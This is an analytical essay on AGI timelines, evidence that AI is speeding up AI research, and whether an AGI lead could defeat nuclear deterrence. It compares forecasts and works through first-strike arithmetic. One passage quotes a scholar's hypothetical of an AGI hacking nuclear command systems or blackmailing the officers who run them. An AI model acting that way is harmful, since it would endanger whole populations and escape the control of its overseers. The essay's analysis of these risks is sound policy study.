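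Arithmetic is no longer a useful test of AI, because a model can multiply long numbers correctly by writing and running a short program, without having learned the rule. Advanced mathematics is a better test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026. The next month, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and warned that the results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors.

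A mathematician at Anthropic has also claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with help from the company's Claude model. Common Dreams describes the claim as unverified. Even without it, "shallow reasoning" no longer describes what the best models do in mathematics.

But mathematics may be unusually favorable for AI because a computer can check many of the answers. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, calls AI's abilities "spiky". He considers models superintelligent in mathematics in many ways, but says they still fall short in aspects of common sense. He thinks superintelligence could nevertheless be a year to 18 months away, so he evidently expects these gaps to close quickly.

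### Longer tasks and the errors in them

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can finish. It times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Those figures predate a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. For Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, the time horizon was at least 16 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by other groups are closer to four months.

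A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. At four months per doubling, models would reach that length around May 2027, and at seven months, roughly the pace of 2019 to 2025, in early 2028. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so the trend is least certain at the lengths most important to the argument about AGI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update, adds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

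Time horizons also help test Kannegieter's point about errors that build on each other. Suppose a system gets each step of a task right with probability *r* and cannot repair a mistake. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then:

Chance of success = *r*ⁿ

A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent extends that to 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the task it can finish half the time about ten times as long. This is one way modest gains in accuracy could produce the steep trend METR found.

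The same formula assumes that errors are equally likely throughout a task. Under that assumption, a system with a 50 percent chance of finishing a 16-hour task would have an 80 percent chance of finishing a task of about five hours, and a 99 percent chance only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real systems catch some of their own mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, an office that needs work to be right 99 times out of 100 could delegate only tasks much shorter than 16 hours to such a system.

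The doubt about AI's reliability has held up best. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", but people had to step in on more than half of the intern's successful tasks that took four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. An AI that needs a supervisor can speed up research a great deal, but it cannot do what Aschenbrenner expected of his automated researchers.

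### Lindsay's argument about caring

Jon Lindsay gives test scores much less weight and puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero. He accepts that AI will beat people at many specific tasks, as machines long have. By AGI he means a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, and he thinks people who expect one misunderstand what human beings are. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Lindsay thinks this is still true of language models and that they cannot make meaningful moral or institutional commitments.

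This is a philosophical argument, and the evidence that could count against it depends on why caring matters. If a machine must care in order to do some kinds of work well, Lindsay's view predicts failures that anyone can look for. An AI that ran a hospital for a year, dealt with conflicts nobody had told it how to resolve, and did as well as a good human manager would count against that view. If caring is simply part of what Lindsay means by intelligence, no performance could refute him. But then he could be right and machines could still take over most cognitive work, which is what most people who forecast AGI are talking about.

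An estimate near zero also requires Lindsay to be nearly certain that his account of intelligence is right. If he allowed a 10 percent chance that it was mistaken, and a 30 percent chance of AGI by 2041 in that case, his overall estimate would have to be at least 3 percent.

Others held similar views in 2026. CNAS's *The Modern Mythology of AI* (2026), a commentary first published in Quillette, says that AI "can't replicate actual thought". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Newport's claim could be refuted because it is about two named companies, but the CNAS claim has the same problem as Lindsay's until someone defines "actual thought".

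### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI began to improve itself, it could progress faster than every trend described so far. The best evidence on whether this has started comes from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including scores for unreleased models.

They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

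Speedup = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

Anthropic was moving at an estimated 1.9 times its old pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

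The estimate surprised some people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that six weeks earlier Anthropic's own estimate had been at least 1.5 times.

However, the number depends on how one calculates it. Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump when Mythos appeared. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check,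 and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders cannot settle these questions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but defended the cuts. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that publishing what drives the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster. That reason is plausible, but because of the cuts, readers must rely largely on METR's judgment for the most important finding about self-improvement. METR takes no money from AI companies, though one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

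By contrast, in research released later in November, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, even though many employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes OpenAI's data as richer than what METR could publish. The two companies may differ, or one of the measurements may be misleading. Either way, a doubling at one company does not establish that the same is happening across the industry.

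Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with sample-size and framing problems. But the polls and the main estimate need not conflict. By the bottleneck formula used earlier for a company's product cycle, a twelvefold speedup on about half the work would make the whole process only about 1.8 times as fast.

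AI may now be doing a larger share of AI research and development. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's work in this area, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude leads. According to McCandlish's summary, METR believes AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

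### When a speedup becomes a runaway

An intelligence explosion requires each advance to speed up the next one by more than the remaining problems get harder, so doubling the speed of research is not enough by itself. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each later generation takes a fixed fraction *k* of the time the one before it took.

| *k* | Time for five generations | What happens |
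|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 months | Steady progress |
| 0.9 | 49 months | Gradual acceleration |
| 0.5 | 23 months | Runaway progress |

If *k* is 0.5, an endless series of generations would in theory take only 24 months, so in practice progress would continue until it hit some physical limit. METR measured Anthropic's current rate of progress, but one measurement isn't enough to determine *k*. The skeptics quoted by Mother Jones note that recent gains came with huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. Progress would stop accelerating if researchers got twice as much done but each discovery took twice as much work.

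METR looked for such obstacles and saw no evidence of major limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This weakens Kannegieter's argument about data, at least for the near future. But METR said it was not confident in the finding, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

Anthropic has its own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had as of July 15 had crossed that threshold, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, that the company has passed the point it calls "dramatic acceleration".

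### The dates people give

Some forecasters have changed their minds more than once. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, moved its dates later at the end of 2025. Its new model predicted superintelligence in 2034, and Daniel Kokotajlo's own forecast was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Less than a year later, after METR's report, he wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all".

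The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar change. Earlier in 2026 he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He had watched AI improve rapidly in subjects where answers are easy to check, and concluded that it would improve rapidly at AI research too. His argument is weakest where good research depends on choosing a worthwhile question, because that choice is much harder to check than a proof.

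This shift reached the military press within days, when Defense One published an article on November 19 about experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, gave the reason as a possible runaway loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces it. Some people who already feared AI think others now expect superintelligence too soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worries that people treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

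Larger panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey on AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% of every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a forecasting site, collects forecasts of the date of the "first general AI system".

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
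| AI researchers surveyed before 2024, as cited by Kannegieter | Even chance that AI automates complex knowledge work such as AI research | 2060 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 (median) |
| The same institute's superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 (median) |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
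| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |

These forecasts do not all concern the same event. An AI could automate research inside one company years before it outperformed top professionals in every occupation. The institute's survey also came before METR's report, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The experts could still be right about AGI, because AI's remaining weaknesses could take decades to fix even if test scores rise faster than the experts expected.

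Kokotajlo's reversals show how sensitive the early dates are to each year's news. A small change in the estimated rate of acceleration can move a forecast by several years. Ignoring strong new evidence to look consistent would be a mistake, but so would planning around one particular year.

### Which skeptical arguments need a distant date

Kannegieter's policy advice depends heavily on having time. He argued that ten more years would allow progress in safety research and diplomacy, and would avoid the need for desperate steps such as nationalizing AI companies or shutting out foreign researchers. If AI can do its own research by 2028, most of that time disappears. Horowitz and Kahn's comparison of AI competition to a marathon has the same weakness, because it assumes the competition will last about a generation. Lindsay's claim that automated war will need more human judgment also fails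 if machines acquire that judgment.

Kannegieter also resisted early dates for AGI because he saw a parallel with the red scares and the domino theory of the Cold War, when fear of imminent, total defeat led American leaders into some of their worst decisions. This warning applies even if AGI might be near, since leaders who are certain of a deadline can justify almost any action to meet it.

Other skeptical arguments do not depend on the date. Weisiger assumes that AGI exists but denies that its owner could conquer a nuclear power. RAND researchers found physical obstacles to killing everyone, which a superintelligent system would face in 2028 as much as in 2060. Companies have a financial interest in alarm whether AGI is near or far. The argument that armies adopt technology slowly also applies in either case, though an early AGI would leave them less time to test what they adopt.

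The charge that a delay would help China is stronger if AGI is near, so officials who dismiss that possibility have to explain why a short delay would be so dangerous.

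## Would the first state with AGI gain a decisive advantage?

People who expect AGI to settle the rivalry between the United States and China often compare it to the atomic bomb. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel expects AI to transform world politics in this century as nuclear weapons did in the last, and notes that world leaders increasingly suggest the effect could be even greater. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that rivals can neither resist nor deter the state that holds it. The biggest obstacle to gaining one is the nuclear weapons that some rivals already have.

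### How AI differs from the bomb

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A device with one main use | A technology that can improve almost any weapon, factory or office |
| How others learn that a state has it | A test explosion, which instruments detect from far away | No agreed test or threshold |
| What a builder needs | Enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce | Scarce chips for training, but the finished model is software that a thief can copy |
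| What outsiders can see | Special reactors and enrichment plants | Data centers that look alike whatever they are computing |

AI has no finish line, Horowitz and Kahn argue, so there may be no single day on which its owner becomes much stronger. An atomic bomb, by contrast, could destroy a city on the day it was finished. Outsiders might also fail to notice the change. American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, within days, but no instrument can detect that a company has trained an AGI.

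A lead in AI is also easier to steal than a lead in nuclear weapons. A country that steals plans for a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, but a stolen model will run on any sufficiently large stock of chips. A country with many more chips than the thief can still run more copies and get more work done.

### Why arms control fits AI badly

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so inspectors would have to examine a system closely to tell them apart. AI is also used throughout the economy and the military, so a close examination would reveal much else. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because it is confined to a few places, and an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector checking an AI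 model might need its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it, which could expose both military weaknesses and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

They add that AI makes other weapons harder to recognize. Warships have needed quarters and life support for their crews. A self-steering cargo ship needs neither, so a navy could fit one with missile launchers and it would still look like a cargo ship.

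Governments can, however, choose to make military equipment look different from civilian equipment. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to survive an attack and left the space rockets above ground. This also let outsiders tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe want a "cartel" of leading states and AI companies to deliberately create similar differences. Military AI might carry a digital watermark, run on special hardware or stay on separate networks. Members would share military AI only with countries that followed the rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts nuclear exports.

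A watermark identifies the AI systems that a government has declared, but inspectors would still need a way to find hidden ones. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that governments would be tempted to cheat. They think their plan for governing AI could work only if a secret lead would be short and small, and if it would not give the first state with AGI a decisive advantage with which it could eliminate its rivals.

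Miles Brundage is more hopeful, and would begin inspections with the chips. A chip can perform only a limited number of calculations per second, so inspectors could ask a country to account for how it had used most of its computing power, and try to shrink the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute". Nuclear inspectors track uranium in much the same way. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that AI has a choke point comparable to uranium, and cite DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American export controls. Chips are still the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material, even though controls on them can be evaded.

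The early nuclear age is also a reason to doubt that a monopoly on AGI would be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

### Why nuclear weapons protect weak states

James Fearon's chapter in the collection is the fullest argument against a decisive advantage. He uses "AGI" broadly, to cover everything from today's models to superintelligence, because people have predicted a military revolution from all of them. He argues that none would end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear-armed states.

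Fearon starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons changed war by letting a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States and 2 percent as many as China, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and the United States has not been able to stop its weapons program despite having thousands more warheads.

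If that is right, an economic boom would not let the owner of AGI conquer a nuclear rival. Before 1945, a larger economy could support a larger army, which could take the enemy's capital. Fearon compares great-power wars of that period to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and serious conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so it matters which side cares more about the outcome. Nuclear powers can still fight, especially over places such as Taiwan that both care about intensely, but neither can safely try to overthrow the other's government.

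To change this, AGI would have to give its owner either a first strike that reliably disarmed the enemy or a nearly perfect defense.

### Four limits on what AGI could do

Fearon complains that debates about AGI often resemble Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He imagines an exchange of threats and replies:

- AGI breaks into a country's nuclear command system. The country can "air-gap" the system, or cut it off from outside networks.
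- AGI brainwashes or blackmails the officers who run the system, or even the country's leaders. Fearon is not sure what anyone could do, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.
- AGI builds a perfect missile shield. The rival can smuggle small nuclear bombs into the country, perhaps alongside illegal drugs.
- AGI detects every smuggler. Fearon replies, "That would really be something."

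If AGI could have unlimited powers, he argues, the only rational policy is to destroy all AGI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough to trust even one's own government with godlike powers. This argument is a serious problem for people who cite unlimited powers as a reason to race, but less so for those who want to ban superintelligence, since they already think nobody should build it.

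To make the debate more concrete, Fearon proposes four limits:

1. Physics. AGI will not invent travel faster than light, for example.
2. Randomness. If a general chooses a plan of attack by flipping a coin in private, AGI cannot know the choice in advance.
3. Complexity and missing information. AGI cannot reliably predict the result of a long chain of events when it lacks the facts and small differences change the outcome. It could not have said months ahead whether it would rain in Beijing on a particular day.
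4. Coordination. AGI might design a brilliant drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of small decisions and resolve their disagreements. Some questions, such as how to share out health care fairly, depend on values and have no technical solution.

He admits that these limits are loose. Randomness protects a plan only until somebody carries it out. If a crew picks its hiding place at random, a machine can't predict where it will go, but a satellite can still watch it drive there. Coordination slows the owner of AGI but doesn't stop it. The third limit matters most to nuclear deterrence, because a first strike is a long chain of events that nobody can rehearse.

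### The arithmetic of a first strike

To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, missile trucks, bombers, silos and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. If the attacker destroys each weapon with probability *p*, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, then for *n* weapons:

Chance that no weapon survives = *p*ⁿ

Against 300 weapons, a 99 percent chance of destroying each one gives only about a 5 percent chance of destroying them all.

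| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

To be 99 percent confident of complete success, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.997 percent against each weapon. Even a large improvement in test results could therefore leave a first strike far too risky. Fearon points out that a strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody could test the whole operation beforehand, so even an AGI could not reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

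But a leader might not insist on destroying every weapon. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* sets a lower standard: the attacker must destroy almost all the launchers and avoid "unacceptable damage". If an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of the 300 weapons, the chance that five or fewer survive is about 92 percent. This calculation doesn't show how many cities a government would be willing to lose. Five nuclear weapons could still destroy five cities, and Weisiger thinks that even one successful retaliation could be intolerable.

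Missile defense would also improve the attacker's odds. Suppose the attacker could shoot down 90 percent of the surviving weapons, each carrying one warhead. Each original weapon would then have a 0.1 percent chance of reaching its target, and the chance that none got through would rise from 5 percent to 74 percent. Fearon treats first strikes and defenses mostly as separate problems, but a government could combine them even if neither was fully effective.

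### One attack that disables many weapons

The 5 percent figure also assumes that each weapon's fate is independent of the others. This would be false if an attacker could disable the command system, because one success might keep every weapon on the ground. If *c* is the chance of shutting down the whole system, then:

Chance of no retaliation = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ

If *c* is 50 percent and the figures for the weapons stay the same, the chance of no retaliation rises from 5 percent to about 52 percent. A large arsenal may not protect a country if all its weapons depend on the same channel for orders.

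Fearon gives two replies. First, the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The attacker would still face most of the original problem, although it would have more time, and the defender could not launch the weapons before they were hit. Second, countries can protect their command systems by isolating them more strictly, encrypting their signals, and giving senders and receivers printed tables of random codes, which cannot be stolen over a network.

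Some measures that would make a country harder to disarm would also make it more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake. Fearon notes that a country could program its missiles before launch so that they needed no further instructions, and compares the risk to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which nobody can call off a nuclear attack. In his chapter, Karl Mueller mentions automatic retaliation as the extreme way to make a threat believable.

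### Finding the weapons

Fearon relies partly on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Geist thinks AI could not make a disarming first strike possible. He concentrates on sensor fusion, the combining of signals from satellites, radars, microphones and other instruments to identify and locate objects. According to Fearon, Geist argues that missing information and complexity together make this problem too hard for any physically possible computer.

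If sensors detect 20 similar trucks on each of three days, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match the sightings to individual trucks. A computer can avoid checking every one by discarding matches that would require a truck to drive impossibly fast. But decoys add plausible matches, and the defender can build more decoys or make them more convincing.

Decoys also use up the attacker's weapons. If a country hid 300 real launchers among 2,700 convincing fakes, and the attacker could fire at only 1,500 targets, about 150 real launchers would escape even if every shot hit. The attacker could build more missiles, but each would probably cost more than a fake.

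Geist's argument is strongest against the claim that AGI could guarantee success. Many problems that no computer can solve perfectly in a reasonable time have approximate solutions that are good enough in practice. An attacker could also avoid part of the problem with better information, for example from a spy who knew where the launchers were. But a first strike leaves very little room for approximation, as the difference between 99 and 99.9 percent shows.

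Defenders can also move weapons to places where they are harder to find. Fearon relays a suggestion that, if AGI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy antisubmarine forces. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that could perhaps wait on the seabed, partly out of concern about American missile defense.

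Russia's torpedo also illustrates why Fearon considers a perfect defense even less likely than a perfect first strike. A defender would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably and their decoys, as well as torpedoes, ships and smugglers. Ukraine showed that smuggling can work in wartime when it hid drones deep inside Russia and used them to attack airfields.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology at the White House National Security Council, reach similar conclusions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they call the ability to strike back the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. As Rodriguez summarizes their view, AI may improve targeting, but physics and countermeasures limit how much this helps.

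### Clever plans meet other clever plans

Weisiger extends the argument to war in general, since each side in a competition avoids being predictable. If a defender chooses at random among ten equally good positions, even a perfect strategist has only a one-in-ten chance of guessing right. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and it is why a more intelligent player can still lose often. But the defender needs secrecy and ten good options, and a country with only one workable defense would gain nothing by choosing at random.

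Weisiger expects a new military AGI to have blind spots too, since current systems solve hard problems but fail unexpectedly at basic ones. Enemies would look for these failures. He considers cyberwar the most plausible area for a large AGI advantage, but notes that Russia had every reason to use its best cyberweapons against Ukraine and still did not disable Ukrainian society. Russia's hackers were human, so their failure is better evidence of how well societies recover than of the limits of an AGI.

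Armies respond to each battlefield innovation. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with simple nets as well as jamming. A successful weapon becomes the enemy's main target, and modern firepower destroys equipment quickly, so an army with AGI would have to keep replacing its drones and vehicles. Factory output would limit what the AGI could achieve. Fearon suspects that AGI would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them.

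He identifies one worrying exception. A state might gain a large but temporary conventional advantage if it alone could find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications and sensors. If both sides could penetrate each other's networks, neither would trust its systems enough to start a complicated operation, which might make war slightly less likely.

Victory would not guarantee control, either. Weisiger points out that the United States had enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the form of government it wanted. He doubts that AGI could find a message that would persuade people to act against their basic interests. People might dismiss any message that suited the occupier as machine-made propaganda and resist harder. He expects that even a country with a reliable nuclear monopoly would face political limits, because nuclear powers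 have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons.

This last argument assumes that the victor wants to govern people and cares about the losses involved. A government that wanted only to destroy a rival's weapons program, or to keep others from building AGI, would need less cooperation from the population than an occupier does.

### The case for a decisive lead

A commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies AI and law, agrees with Fearon that the effect on nuclear deterrence is what matters, and calls it the most important strategic question about AGI, ahead of who develops it first. But it assumes less readily than Fearon that deterrence would survive, and describes a system that disables another country's arsenal so that the system's owner can make nuclear threats without fear of retaliation.

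Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could let one power disarm its nuclear rivals for the first time since the late 1950s. His argument depends on AI speeding up the design and deployment of new weapons. The countermeasures Fearon describes take time, because a country has to notice the danger, agree on a response, and then build the decoys or move the submarines. Fearon himself says that how fast a country does this depends on politics and organization. If AI research accelerated sharply, one side might field several new systems before the other had countered the first.

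The attacker would face delays too, because it would have to build sensors and missiles, and the habits that slow military adoption would affect it as much as the defender. Rivals might also see the construction. Some countermeasures, such as sending more submarines to sea, use equipment that a nuclear power already has. Pimpale's scenario therefore requires a lead that lasts through manufacturing and deployment, which is longer than one new model provides. A purely digital attack would avoid much of this delay, so it is the more worrying possibility if AGI arrives suddenly.

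The first state with AGI might also gain a decisive advantage through economic growth. A February 2026 RAND report introduces the idea of a "decisive economic advantage", in which an early lead in AGI reinforces itself and becomes lasting dominance. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) cites modeling in which AGI could double global productivity in three years, or about 26 percent growth a year, if it takes 2,500 times as much computing as today's largest training runs. If only one country grew that fast for nine years, its economy would become eight times as large, while a rival's growing at 3 percent would become only 1.3 times as large. But the modeling covers the whole world and does not show that one country could keep the gains.

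Fearon argues that a rich country still cannot conquer a nuclear-armed one. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Weisiger accepts that military AI would widen the gap between armies that use it well and those that do not, and that great powers care about many issues on which nuclear weapons do not deter. A state with AGI might therefore dominate most of the world's governments, take over markets and win away its rival's allies without attacking the rival. That would be less than a decisive advantage over China or the United States, but it would still change world power enormously.

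CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, which Jacob Stokes wrote in August 2026, examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops. It does not assume that the first state to build AGI would dominate, but it takes the possibility seriously enough to discuss what the losing side might do. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes passages in which Stokes lists much the same steps as *Superintelligence Strategy*, from sabotage to bombing. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and he calls missile and bomb strikes the most dangerous option.

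These options are one reason to doubt that the advantage would be decisive, because a leading state whose data centers are open to attack does not yet have a decisive advantage. Using them could also start a war over AGI before anyone knew whether the advantage was real.

### Wars over an advantage that may not exist

Mueller's warning about mistaken beliefs applies most directly to preventive attack, in which a state uses force now because it expects a rival to become much stronger later. Japan's leaders took this desperate gamble in 1941, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they believed they were about to lose a decisive race.

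Leaders might favor attacking a rival even if they thought the danger was unlikely. Suppose they believed that falling under the rival's control would be ten times as bad as the war an attack would start. An attack certain to stop the rival would be worth it to them if they thought the chance of falling under its control was above 10 percent. If the attack would work only half the time, the threshold would be 20 percent. Even if Fearon is right about what AGI can do, his argument might not reassure a government that gives him an 80 percent chance of being right.

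Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, studied how AI might change deterrence, drawing on interviews with senior national security leaders. All four authors are at OpenAI. According to SLDinfo's summary, the paper distinguishes two cases. If AI brings gradual benefits, the country that is behind loses more by fighting than by falling somewhat further behind. If AI brings a sudden and decisive advantage, that country must either strike while it can or accept permanent inferiority. Intelligence agencies would struggle to tell a government which case it was in, because they have no established measures of AI power comparable to their counts of nuclear weapons.

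Mueller nevertheless thinks that deterrence would usually work. Governments have hated and feared one another throughout history, but wars between them are rare, and leaders try to avoid knowingly taking large risks. China might even prefer to let American companies work out how to build AGI, then steal or copy the results and put the technology to better use. Mueller worries more about limited attacks, such as sabotage or the murder of a researcher, because an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation.

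He groups the ways to prevent such attacks into three approaches, each with a cost.

| Approach | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Stronger defenses, backup data centers | A rival can attack whatever remains unprotected |
| Threaten | Retaliation against the attacker | The victim may not know who attacked, or may not dare to respond |
| Reassure | Shared technology, openness about research | It may help the rival catch up or plan an attack |

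The approaches can conflict. Mutual sabotage, as proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, works only if each side can reach the other's data centers, while Mueller's first approach would make them harder to reach. He prefers measures that frighten nobody, such as better ways to identify attackers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops this preference into a plan to make the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower became safer once its weapons could survive a first strike. If an attack would achieve little, a rival has less reason to launch one, whatever it believes about AGI.

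Mueller also advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate AGI's military power, though he recognizes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate it. The reaction to Stokes's report shows how such talk can sound abroad. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls the discussion of strikes "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warns that these ideas could become official policy, since people move between CNAS and the government. It also reports that Stokes acknowledged the danger of escalation. The article presents one analyst's list of options as evidence of hostile American intentions, though it does not show what Chinese leaders privately believe.

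### Threats that nuclear weapons do not deter

Fearon still thinks AGI could be dangerous. Of the five problems that Mitre and Predd described, he thinks decisive weapons and a shift in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or preventive attacks. He worries more about nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction. He writes that if AGI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious disease, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

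States are easier to deter because they can suffer retaliation and a disease may infect their own people, while a lone attacker may not care about either. Such attackers have had great difficulty making and spreading biological weapons on a large scale, but a disease that spread by itself would remove much of that difficulty. Fearon hopes that AGI would also help to design vaccines. He thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in keeping these abilities from terrorists, as the United States and the Soviet Union had in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But he expects rules to be hard to write and harder to enforce, because medical research needs much of the same knowledge.

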